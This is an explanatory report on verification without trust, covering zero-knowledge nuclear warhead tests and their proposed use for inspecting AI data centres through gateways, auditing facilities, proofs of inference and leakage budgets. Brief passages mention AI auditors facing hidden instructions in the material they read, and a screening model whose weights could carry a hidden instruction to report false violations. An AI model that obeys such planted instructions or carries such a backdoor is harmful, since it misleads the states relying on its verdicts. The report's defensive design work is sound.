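A dishonest host could make preloads to match its fakes. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly assign the sets of preloaded detectors to the objects, one of which is the reference warhead. If detectors preloaded for a fake end up behind the reference warhead, the total will be wrong.

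With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. In slides for a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

Now suppose there are ten objects, nine of them fakes with matching preloads. The host escapes detection if the one honest preload happens to go to the reference, which has a 10 percent chance. Otherwise there is a mismatch, but random noise might hide it, say one time in ten. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates the total chance of escape as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. A second independent round would reduce it to less than 4 percent.

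### Steel cubes in place of a warhead

Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a bubble big enough to photograph. The bubbles stay in place, so a tube can hold a preload of bubbles and add to it later. Pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could rig.

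The "warhead" was a pattern of five-centimetre steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium cover, with seven detectors behind it. The researchers added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, enough for nearly 1,200 bubbles per detector with no object present. They then tested one matching pattern and four fakes:

| Object | Chance that a genuine item would look at least this different |
|---|---|
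| Matching pattern | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching pattern looked like ordinary noise, and the system easily caught the three larger changes. The aluminium cube was harder to detect. A rule that rejected any result a genuine warhead would produce less than 5 percent of the time would have caught it, but would also reject one genuine warhead in twenty. Testing ten genuine warheads would carry a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With a 1 percent limit, the fake would have passed.

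Quadrupling the exposure would make a difference stand out twice as clearly, because noise grows only with the square root of the count, but each test would then take nearly three hours. Even at the original 40 minutes, testing a thousand warheads from five angles each would take one neutron source more than four months of continuous operation. Inspectors under a treaty would probably need several sources or have to test only a sample.

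The experiment did not fully meet the secrecy standard either. The scatter in the results still depended slightly on the reference object, because the preloads were based on only ten images of it. The researchers also assumed that inspectors could only count the bubbles in the tubes. Neutrons make some materials faintly radioactive, and an inspector who could measure that radioactivity in the tubes might learn about the preload. The test used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it does not show how well the method would detect a realistic fake.

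### Hiding the measurement behind a foil

Steel and uranium can cast similar shadows, and two isotopes of uranium differ even less. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore designed a test that responds to particular isotopes. They send high-energy photons through the warhead, where each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies. The photons that pass through then hit a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The foil also absorbs photons at those energies and re-emits some, which a detector counts.

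In a simplified example, suppose 40 percent of the photons at one energy get through the warhead, and the foil would produce 50 counts from the full beam. The detector then records 20 counts. It would also record 20 if 20 percent got through and the foil produced 100, so the inspectors can't tell how much the warhead absorbs. But if the reference warhead and the object under test both give 20 with the same foil, they absorb the same amount. The host must never let the inspectors run the foil without a warhead in the beam, because they would learn the foil's strength and could then calculate how much the warhead absorbs.

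In a proof-of-concept experiment, an MIT team tested this idea on stand-ins for genuine and fake warheads and could tell them apart with high confidence. Later MIT work replaced the photons with slow neutrons, which a more compact machine can supply. Kowitt and colleagues note that their earlier neutron systems recorded a full spectrum, which contains so much data that it is hard for the host to prove that no secret is left in it.

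#### Five hundred parts and no software

A 2026 design discards nearly all of the neutron spectrum before anyone can record it. A machine fires short bursts of neutrons through the object at a detector two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons at an energy that corresponds to an arrival time of about 56 millionths of a second. A circuit counts the neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 millionths of a second and, for comparison, those that arrive between 95 and 105, where uranium absorbs little. It blocks the rest, and a row of lights shows the count.

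The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, and no software. Either side can X-ray the parts or take them apart, and only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal. Changing the time windows means adjusting the circuit by hand, so a digital machine would be easier to adapt.

At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the team compared a thin plate of highly enriched uranium with a "hoax" plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. They divided the count in the first window by the count in the second. The ratio was 0.37 for the enriched plate and 0.48 for the hoax, a gap six times the measurement uncertainty. Measurements of the enriched plate on two different days agreed closely.

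This was an easy test, since the two plates were near opposite extremes of enrichment. The team had no plutonium to measure and did not test fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. It also left out data from days when the neutron source was unstable and count rates varied by more than 15 percent. Even with the simple circuit, the detector, its power supply and the cables still need checking, and someone could swap in a rigged part during shipping.

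#### What a thousand measurements reveal

The original MIT method protects the warhead's shape by using a single-pixel detector, so each measurement gives one number instead of an image. One number is not enough to reconstruct an object. But inspectors have to measure from several directions to catch a fake with the wrong shape, and each additional number gives them more information about the warhead's shape.

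In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) tested how much of an object's internal structure could be recovered from single-pixel measurements. Kemp had helped to invent the method. They simulated spheres with one, two or three layers, calculated 1,030 measurements of each, and added 1 percent noise. A computer program reconstructed a coarse picture of the layers from those measurements alone.

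The program assumed a perfectly symmetrical object with a known centre, and the simulation left out the secret foil, both of which made the task easier. Fichtlscherer and colleagues therefore showed that a detector with one pixel gives no permanent protection, but not that a real inspection would reveal a warhead's design. A treaty using such a detector should limit the number of measurements and not let inspectors choose every angle. The bubble detectors have an advantage because, with accurate preloads, a matching warhead gives the same flat result from every angle, however often the inspectors repeat the test.

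### Is the reference warhead real?

If the reference is a fake, the inspectors will approve every copy of it and may reject the genuine warheads.

The usual proposal is to let the inspectors pick a missile that is ready for use and take the reference warhead from it. A state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to arm many of them with dummies. If 5 percent carried dummies, a random choice would still find a real warhead 95 percent of the time. The inspectors then have to keep the reference sealed or in view, because swapping it later would defeat the scheme. To make this easier, Philippe and colleagues suggest that the host prepare its preloads from other warheads of the same type, so that the reference never leaves joint custody. Each type of warhead would need its own reference.

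Inspectors also need to know how many warheads exist, since a host could present a hundred genuine ones and hide fifty more. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that tracks each warhead through its life. Whenever a warhead moves or changes status, its owner sends the other state a cryptographic commitment to the new record and a zero-knowledge proof that the change was allowed. The proof might show that the warhead went to a permitted site without revealing which one. The other state can later ask to see selected records and compare them with what its inspectors find.

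The system combines American and Russian hash functions so that the two countries don't have to agree on whose cryptography to trust. It is secure as long as at least one of the functions is. Its developers demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

The passport can prove that the records obey the rules, but not that they are true. Perry argues that the United States and Russia already keep accurate databases, because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous, and that foreign intelligence might expose a false database. This is plausible for warheads already in the database, but less convincing for a warhead that a government leaves out from the beginning, because there would be no record to check. The method therefore depends on physical inspections and intelligence to find undeclared weapons.

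### When an honest test goes wrong

A host that presents a fake loses some of its secrecy, because the inspectors see where the fake differs from the reference. That may help deter cheating, but an honest host that makes a mistake could lose secrecy in the same way.

In the four-detector example, suppose the staff turn on the neutron source before putting the warhead in place. Each detector adds a full 1,000 counts to its preload, so the totals are 1,700, 1,300, 1,500 and 1,100. Subtracting each from 2,000 gives 300, 700, 500 and 900, which is the secret picture of the warhead. A tilted warhead or a mix-up between two types would reveal less, but an honest host would still have leaked something.

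The host could ask to see the results first and withdraw any test that accidentally revealed design information, but a cheating host would then withdraw every test that caught it. Limiting withdrawals and counting each one against the host would help, but would leave some risk of both undetected cheating and accidental leaks. Rehearsing with harmless objects would be a simpler precaution, because most accidental leaks come from poor handling.

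### From the laboratory to a treaty

According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. But more than 25 states belong to a partnership on disarmament verification, and researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published their own zero-knowledge scheme in 2025.

The newer methods have so far protected information only about cubes, plates and simulated spheres. The 1967 inspectors examined real weapons, and much of what they learned came from containers, tools and dust that no detector would have covered. A full trial would therefore have to include the building, the staff and the handling of the weapons as well as the instrument. In 1969, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that the United States hold such a trial, with American inspectors using the actual plant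 and weapon types, before agreeing to admit foreign inspectors.

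## How could rival states inspect each other's AI data centres without trusting each other's devices?

Nuclear researchers have tried for decades to build electronic instruments that two rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple ones. An AI data centre may hold more than 100,000 specialised chips, each far more complicated than an information barrier, and the host owns and runs all of them. In a working paper from June 2026, Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to make advanced chips that both sides can trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya proposes that each state use its own computers while the other watches everything that comes out of them.

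### What might an agreement limit?

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training can occupy thousands of chips for months. Developers then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. The same chips can do both, so an operator with permission to serve customers could also use its data centre to train a forbidden model.

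An agreement could limit how much computation goes into training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) gives the example of a US executive order that temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cankaya thinks governments would learn too little from totals like this and might want stricter rules. Developers might have to report every model during training and get approval before using it, even inside the company. The agreement might also ban certain uses, such as fraud or help with biological weapons. That ban would be the hardest to check, because people can send forbidden requests to an approved model.

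Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts. Inspectors have to establish that the host described its declared work accurately, that this work was allowed, that the machines they know about did no undeclared work, and that the host has no machines they don't know about.

AI data centres hold many secrets. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without paying to train it. Training methods may be even harder to protect, because a valuable one might fit on a single page, while a large model's weights take up a thousand gigabytes or more. The chips also process customers' private conversations and may do military work. Allowed and forbidden work look alike, and the chips serve much of the economy, so AI computing probably falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

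### From Shavit's proposal to network taps

Shavit made an early proposal in 2023. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, software built into each chip would save copies of the weights at intervals during training, hash them, and store the hashes or send them to a server the inspecting state trusts. Inspectors could later repeat the training between two saved copies and check whether the result matched. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for computations of this size, and suggested that both states agree on a neutral group of computers to do the checking.

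Rivals would find both parts hard to accept, because the inspecting state would have to believe reports from chips in the host's possession, and the host would have to send its most valuable secrets to a computer it did not control.

In later designs, the host still commits to a record that inspectors can test afterwards, but many record data at the cables instead of the chips. One of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' survey is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, describes "digital perimeters" that commit to all the traffic of a group of computers.

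Another approach, called FlexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that keeps records and wipes its secrets if anyone opens the case. That still requires both states to trust a chip. New chips also take years to develop, while Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

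### What happens to a message at the gateway?

Cankaya and colleagues describe a "Secure Gateway Device" that sits on the cables between the data centre's computers and the outside world. When a customer sends an encrypted question to an AI model, the host's equipment decrypts it and sends it through the gateway to the chips. The answer comes back the same way.

Data travels in packets. Each packet has a header, which works like the address on an envelope, and a payload, which holds the contents. An outgoing packet goes through these steps:

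1. A component called a warden cleans the header. It sets unused parts to zero and replaces any values in which the host could have hidden a message.
2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no information.
3. A processor that the inspecting state trusts hashes the payloads of a group of packets. It sends only the hash along a separate optical fibre.
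4. A splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy of the output. The host calculates the same hash from its own record of the traffic and checks that nothing else went out.
5. The hash passes through equipment that the host controls, which sends it on at a time the hash processor did not choose.
6. Another splitter shows the inspecting state's processor what the host's equipment sent, so it can check that the hash is unchanged.

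The splitters contain no electronics. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres that divide the light between them, and either side can examine one under a microscope. The host's re-timing equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything the inspecting state's processor might have hidden in the light. Re-timing also prevents leaks like the one in the earlier lamp example.

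The last digits of a precise timestamp could hide a message, so the tap in Cankaya's system sends no timestamps. Instead, each side records when the hash arrives.

The inspecting state has a long list of hashes it cannot read. The host keeps the original data and an index of what each group of hashes represents. To help inspectors choose what to check, the host can give them a simplified index with labels such as "answer to a customer" or "file download". Inspectors don't have to trust the labels, because a later check would expose a false one.

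The splitters let the host see everything the inspecting state's processor sends along the fibre, but not what a hidden radio might transmit, so the host still needs shielding and radio monitoring around any foreign device. UNSCOM's camera relays allegedly contained hidden radio equipment.

Baker and colleagues warn that keeping users' original data also raises confidentiality concerns. A company that would normally delete conversations might have to keep them for as long as the agreement required, leaving a larger archive for thieves from any country to steal. The host could keep the archive encrypted on its own premises, but would have to be able to produce any part of it on request.

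### Flipping a coin together

Some header values have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might be able to hijack a connection. The warden therefore can't replace them by a fixed rule. But if one side picked the random values, it could use them to encode a message.

The two sides can generate the values together. Suppose the host's device picks 0110 and the inspecting state's device picks 1011. Each device sends a cryptographic commitment to its number before either device reveals its number. They then compare the numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. If either side picked its number at random, the result is random too.

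The devices prepare these values in bulk beforehand and use them in strict order, so packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. Both sides can use splitters to check that the warden used the right value.

### What happens when inspectors open a sample?

The inspecting state can later pick hashes at random and challenge the host to explain them. It sends the challenge over a one-way link into a closed auditing facility inside the host's data centre. According to Cankaya, the facility could be as small as three server racks.

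The host supplies the original data and the settings needed to repeat the computation. At least three separate groups of computers receive identical copies, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Their parts and software come from different suppliers, so that a single flaw is less likely to affect all three. Each group does the following:

1. It checks that the data matches the hashes and the host's index.
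2. It repeats the computation and compares the result with what the gateway recorded.
3. It judges whether the work complied with the agreement.

The computers then compare verdicts, and a result leaves only if they agree. The result passes through splitters and is re-timed, like the original hashes. If there is no problem, the result might contain only the hashes that the inspecting state challenged. If there is a violation, it could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data itself.

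If the host cannot produce data that matches its commitment, it fails the challenge. If rerunning the computation gives a different result, the reason is less clear. The host may have lied about the work or the settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned.

If the verdicts differ, the two states have to investigate. Requiring agreement protects the host from a rigged foreign computer, but also lets the host's computers block a guilty verdict. The inspecting state would then know something was wrong, but not what. Much of the system's deterrent effect depends on the rules for investigation, which Cankaya leaves to politicians.

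#### Using a chip without trusting it

A computer simple enough for a state to trust may be too slow to repeat the work of a large AI model. Cankaya suggests that each side divide the job between a small trusted computer and a powerful untrusted chip. The trusted computer gives the chip the model and the input but withholds the host's claimed answer, so a rigged chip cannot just copy it. The chip does the calculation, and the trusted computer compares the result with the host's answer.

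This would help a state that does not make its own advanced chips, since it could use a rival's chips for the heavy computation. It would still have to build the small computer itself or get it from a supplier it trusted.

#### Who decides whether the work was allowed?

Checking whether a model is on an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose requires judgement, and there would be far too much material for people to read. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors inside the closed facility. *Agentic Witnessing*, a published design that Cankaya cites, has an AI auditor read private files and return only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error", which limits the leak to two bits per question by Smith's measure.

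Such an inspector would have to resist instructions hidden in the material it reads, and it could still misjudge an innocent request. But the inspecting state could recheck stored records years later with better software, so a host that cheated would risk being caught later even if the first inspection missed it.

### Will an honest computation give the same answer twice?

AI chips round their results at every step, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI model does billions of such additions, and a small difference can eventually change a word in its answer.

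These mismatches could overwhelm the inspectors. If causes other than cheating produced a mismatch in one check in 10,000, inspectors doing 3,000 checks a day would have a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. At a rate of one in a million, they could expect about one false alarm a year.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. This requires the host to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how it divided the work among its chips. It must also record how many requests each chip handled together, because this number keeps changing. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with four billion weights, but has not yet optimised the program for speed.

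Developers can also write software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Repeating a computation exactly therefore looks like one of the easier problems, at least for inference.

### Three ways to repeat the work in private

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, suggests limiting how much information can leave a data centre without being explained by its declared work. The host has to show that an allowed computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted a randomly chosen output well. A word that the computation predicts with certainty cannot carry a hidden message, while a choice between two equally likely words could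 carry one bit. Inspectors can therefore limit how much information a secret project could send out, even if they don't know what the project is.

The paper offers three ways to repeat the computation while protecting the host's data:

| | Host's computers in the inspecting state's enclosure | Inspecting state's computers in the host's enclosure | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose computers read the secrets?** | The host's | The inspecting state's | The host's |
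| **What must the host trust?** | That the enclosure has no hidden sensors | That nothing but the verdict gets out | That the proof reveals nothing more |
| **What must the inspecting state trust?** | That the computers get no outside help | That the host has not tampered with its computers | That false claims cannot pass |
| **Main cost** | Inspectors see less of what the computers do | Strict guarding of a small facility | Much more computation |

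#### The host computes and the inspecting state controls the walls

The inspecting state controls which data enters the enclosure and checks whether the expected output comes out. The host's secrets stay on its own machines. The host can also use the same type of chip as in the original work, which makes it easier to match the original output exactly. But it has to search the enclosure for sensors that could pick up radio waves or changes in power use.

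Inspectors do not trust the host's computers, so they cannot be sure which program is running, but they can measure how much data goes in and how long the computers take. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that reveals no confidential information and might suit this arrangement. An answer to a customer depends only on a fixed model and what that customer sent, so a computer can repeat the work for one customer separately from the work for others. A large training run cannot be split up this way, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while training a leading model, even with an algorithm designed to do both.

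This kind of test could enforce a ban on training, but not a ban on particular uses, because recipes for soup and nerve gas may be about the same length and take about the same amount of computation to generate.

#### The inspecting state computes and the host controls the walls

Cankaya's closed facility is close to this arrangement, with the host's and a third party's computers added. The inspecting state can examine the work thoroughly, including customers' requests. But the inspecting state's computers read the host's weights and customer data, so Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The host would presumably also insist on destroying the computers' memory once they were no longer needed.

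The inspecting state has to leave its equipment in a rival's building, where the rival might tamper with it. Cameras, seals and random checks would help, but each also gives one side a chance to observe the other.

The states also have to decide how many facilities to build. If every data centre has one, secrets never leave the site, but there are more places to guard. A single shared facility would be easier to protect, but hosts would have to send their data there. Cankaya prefers to keep even encrypted data on the host's premises.

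#### A proof instead of a shared room

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host repeats the computation on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. No foreign computer reads the data, and the inspecting state does not have to trust the host's chips. Both sides must still check that engineers translated the computation into the proof correctly, because a mistake could let a false claim pass.

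The main objection to such proofs since Shavit's proposal has been the amount of computing they need. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, by a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow to prove every request, but one chip could still produce about 108 proofs a day. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, setting aside 100 of them, or 0.05 percent, would allow almost 11,000 proofs a day.

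Leading models are much larger. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times the size would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, if the computation per proof keeps growing with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests. That would still be only 0.5 percent of the data centre's chips, although nobody has shown that the trend holds at that size. Longer requests would also require more computation.

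Standard proof systems hide the weights but require the host to publish the model's architecture (how its parts connect), which many companies keep secret. Researchers have hidden the architecture too, but only for a simpler kind of network. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, and reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation than a full proof. The host commits to every intermediate value in the computation. The inspecting state picks a random path backwards from the output to the input, and checks each value on it against the weights and the values that fed into it. One path covers only a tiny part of a large model, so the check gives weaker assurance than a full proof. It also reveals the values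 on the path unless the host adds further protection, so a host might allow it only inside a closed facility.

### Can a host prove how it trained a model?

A training run is much harder to check than a single answer. For inference, Cankaya's system can put a few hundred chips behind one tap, because each group can answer requests by itself. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the whole cluster would have to sit behind the tap, or engineers would have to tap internal cables that carry far more data.

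Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) note that limits on training currently depend on developers' own reports. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* presents their blueprint for proving facts about a training run, such as how much computation it used, without revealing the model's architecture. The method would cover the rounded arithmetic that chips use. They estimate that the proofs would add less than 10 percent to the cost of training, roughly 100,000 times less than the usual estimate.

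Peigné and colleagues think the system could be ready in about three years, but they list thirteen unsolved problems. The blueprint covers only the main stage of training for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. Some leading models, including DeepSeek's, use only part of their weights at a time, and developers often train models further after the main stage. "Possible" in the title means that the design looks feasible, not that anyone has used it on a leading model.

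Even a perfect proof would cover only the training run the host declared. The host could prove that one model stayed within the limit while training another elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to account for the host's other chips.

### How much can a random sample rule out?

Inspectors can turn the earlier formula for random checks around and ask how much cheating n clean checks rule out. At 95 percent confidence, the answer is any share of false records above roughly 3/n. Cankaya gives these figures:

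| Clean checks | Share of false records ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | More than 2.95% |
| 300 | More than 0.99% |
| 1,000 | More than 0.30% |
| 3,000 | More than 0.10% |
| 10,000 | More than 0.03% |

If 3,000 checks turn up no false records, inspectors can say that they would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding one had more than 0.1 percent of the records been false. The same number of checks is enough for a data centre of any size, so inspectors need to check a smaller share of the records at a larger one.

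The calculation assumes that inspectors choose records at random after the host has committed to them, and that checking a false record always exposes it. If checking exposed a false record only half the time, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks for the same result.

In Cankaya's example, a data centre with 200,000 chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent would be 17 million. This would probably be acceptable for a rule against large secret projects, which need a great deal of computation. It is much less reassuring for a ban on helping with biological weapons, where a single answer could matter. If one request in ten million broke that ban, 3,000 random checks would have only a 0.03 percent chance of finding a violation.

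Repeated inspections raise the chance of catching a host that keeps cheating. If one record in 100,000 is false, inspectors doing 3,000 checks have only a 3 percent chance of finding a false record on a given day, but after a year of daily inspections the chance is above 99.99 percent. This should discourage a covert adversary more than a host that needs to cheat only once.

### What nobody has built yet

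Most of the gateway's parts already exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built wardens that work on fast cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. But they have tested their design only in a software simulation, which ran about 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit cables it is intended for. They call for cybersecurity and physical security specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

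The engineering firm Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that will tap the cables of a rack of Nvidia chips and rerun some of the rack's computations. A test on one rack can show whether the basic method works, but not whether it would protect a large data centre from a hostile government.

#### Guarding the building

The gateway can record only what passes through it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that someone physically monitors the data centre to make sure data has no other way in or out. Their requirements include recording who enters and which equipment they touch, watching the outer perimeter, and measuring radio and sound. The inspecting state's sensors would send only an alarm.

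These precautions bring back some older problems of inspection, because guards and technicians can remember what they see, and both sides have to inspect the sensors. The system lets a host admit fewer foreign inspectors, but it still requires some.

Other checks could limit what the chips do between recorded messages. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates the maximum amount of hidden computation consistent with a data centre's recorded power use. Inspectors could also have the host fill the chips' memory with random data, then request random pieces of it within a short deadline. If the correct pieces arrive in time, there should be no room left for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours if they contain storage drives. Experiments with the method are at an early stage.

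#### Data centres outside the system

Neither the gateway nor the auditing facility can find a data centre that the host has not declared. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude this problem from their design. A state could allow flawless inspections of 20 data centres and train a forbidden model in an undeclared 21st, just as it could present genuine warheads for inspection and hide others.

Checks inside declared buildings cannot reveal how many chips are elsewhere, so both states would also need a reliable count of advanced chips, starting with those already sold. Strict inspections might even encourage states to hide chips, because undeclared chips would become more valuable to a state that wants to cheat. Amodo recommends combining the technical methods with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

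## How much could an AI inspection still leak, and would states accept it?

Cankaya's gateway and closed auditing facility would let only a few kinds of message out of the host's data centre. Two states could set a limit on each kind, and together these limits would form a leakage budget.

### What may leave the building?

The inspecting state would receive hashes of the data centre's traffic all day, and a verdict each time inspectors challenged a sample. It would also see the host's index of labels and would notice if a check produced no verdict. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's proposal, includes digital signatures that prove which device sent a message.

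| Message | What the inspecting state learns | What the agreement should limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Nothing it can read, though their number may show how busy the chips are | Number and timing |
| Index labels | What kinds of work the chips do | Number and detail of labels |
| Verdicts | Whether the sampled work complied | Checks per day and possible answers |
| Fault reports | That a check failed or the computers disagreed | Faults per month |
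| Signatures | Which device sent the message | Any freedom to vary them |

A typical hash is 256 bits long but leaks less than that, because the inspecting state can't read it and the host checks it. The number of hashes may reveal more than their contents. If the gateway sent one for every gigabyte of traffic, for example, the inspecting state could see when the data centre was busy. Sending hashes at a fixed rate would hide this.

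The labels could reveal business information. Cankaya's example data centre handles about 17 billion requests a day. The exact daily count fits in about 34 bits, but a competitor would value it. The host therefore has a reason to keep its labels few and vague, while inspectors want enough detail to choose what to check.

Signatures need a different precaution. The host can recalculate a hash but not a signature, because only the foreign device has the secret key. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same message, and a rigged device could hide information in which one it chooses. The two states should use a method that allows only one valid signature per message.

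### A thousand verdicts a day

If inspectors check 1,000 records a day and each check returns yes or no, the answers can carry at most 1,000 bits a day, or 365,000 a year. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking all of it this way would take about 22 million years.

Small secrets would take much less time to leak. Forty bits can encode four numbers between 1 and 1,000, which might be the most important settings in a model's design. At 1,000 bits a day, leaking them would take about an hour. A 256-bit encryption key would take about six hours, and a page of notes on a training method (3,000 characters at eight bits each) would take 24 days.

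These figures are upper limits. An honest host should pass almost every time, and a spy learns nothing from an unbroken run of passes except that the host complied. A rigged computer has to change some of the verdicts to send a message, and the host would notice when the facility's other computers gave different verdicts.

This protection is weaker if all the computers run the same rigged program. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to update their screening software, with both states signing each program before use. Engineers can read a short program line by line. But if the program is an AI model that screens customers' requests, they can't rule out a hidden instruction by reading its billions of weights. The instruction might be to report a violation whenever the host's model has more than 100 layers, and every computer would then report the same false violation. The host would at least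 know that the accusation was false, so the budget should count unexplained accusations as well as faults.

### How many faults should an agreement allow?

A rigged computer could send a secret one binary digit at a time by disagreeing with the others whenever the next digit was 1. Cankaya wants to contain this leak with an agreed limit on faults. Without a limit, a spy could blame the disagreements on unreliable equipment.

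The limit has to be low, because a rare fault can carry more than one bit. If the inspecting state knows the order of the day's 1,000 checks, a computer that fails only on check 417 has sent the number 417, which is worth about ten bits. The following figures assume that a rigged computer can choose exactly when to fail:

| Faults allowed | Most a spy could send | Time to send 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
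| No limit | 1,000 bits a day | About an hour |
| One a day | 10 bits a day | About 4 days |
| One a month | 15 bits a month | Nearly 3 months |
| One a year | 18 bits a year | Over 2 years |

Reporting results in batches would reduce the leak further. If the facility announced only once a day whether all 1,000 checks had passed, one fault a month could carry about five bits instead of 15. But inspectors would not know which record caused the fault.

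The limit must also allow for accidental failures. If one check in 10,000 fails by accident, there will be about three failures a month. Accidents alone would exceed a limit of six in only about one month in 30, but a spy who used all six failures could send almost 80 bits, enough for two design secrets. If only one check in a million fails by accident, the limit can be one a month, and accidents alone would exceed it less than once a century.

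*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a method that reproduces a chip's rounding exactly. This would reduce accidental mismatches and make deliberate ones harder to hide, so the method could protect the host from leaks as well as catch it cheating.

### What an investigation could reveal

A fault might expose much more if it led to an investigation. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer could examine the disputed data inside the facility, or that a treaty could require a team of people to visit and analyse it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a related system, in which software screens requests to a model for violations. It warns that confirming a suspected violation without leaking sensitive information may be difficult, for political and security reasons.

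An answer of 2,000 word pieces can contain up to about 34,000 bits of information, so opening one such record to human inspectors could reveal as much as a month of verdicts. A spying state might cause faults to get its people into the building. To discourage this, the agreement could require engineers from both sides to examine the computers whose outputs differed before anyone opened the record. A state that had rigged its computer would then risk exposure each time it caused a fault.

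### Hidden traffic out of the host's own chips

Information could also leak from the host's chips to the host's own people outside. This could help the host cheat, though it would not give a rival any secrets. A host that secretly trained a forbidden model behind the gateway would still have to get the model, or some useful results, past the inspecting state's recording equipment.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hidden traffic could still pass through their gateway at a data centre with 200,000 chips, at rates from about one kilobit a day to about 40 megabits a second, depending on the route. Data could also bypass the gateway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Cankaya's overview, also published a survey of defences against this, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The survey suggests tolerating a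 few kilobits a second, because blocking everything would cost far more.

| Rate | One-terabyte model | Page of notes | 40-bit secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit a day | 22 million years | 24 days | About an hour |
| 5 kilobits a second | 51 years | 5 seconds | Less than 0.01 seconds |
| 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days | Less than 0.001 seconds | A millionth of a second |

A thousand verdicts a day can carry at most one kilobit. That rate is too slow to help a host smuggle out a model, but it is very useful to a spy in the auditing facility who wants one design secret. The two states therefore need separate limits for cheating and spying, with a much stricter one for spying.

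The estimate of 40 megabits a second is a worst case. It assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity, that the host controls every answer, and that inspectors tolerate small differences when they repeat a computation. If inspectors can reproduce answers exactly, most of this hidden traffic disappears.

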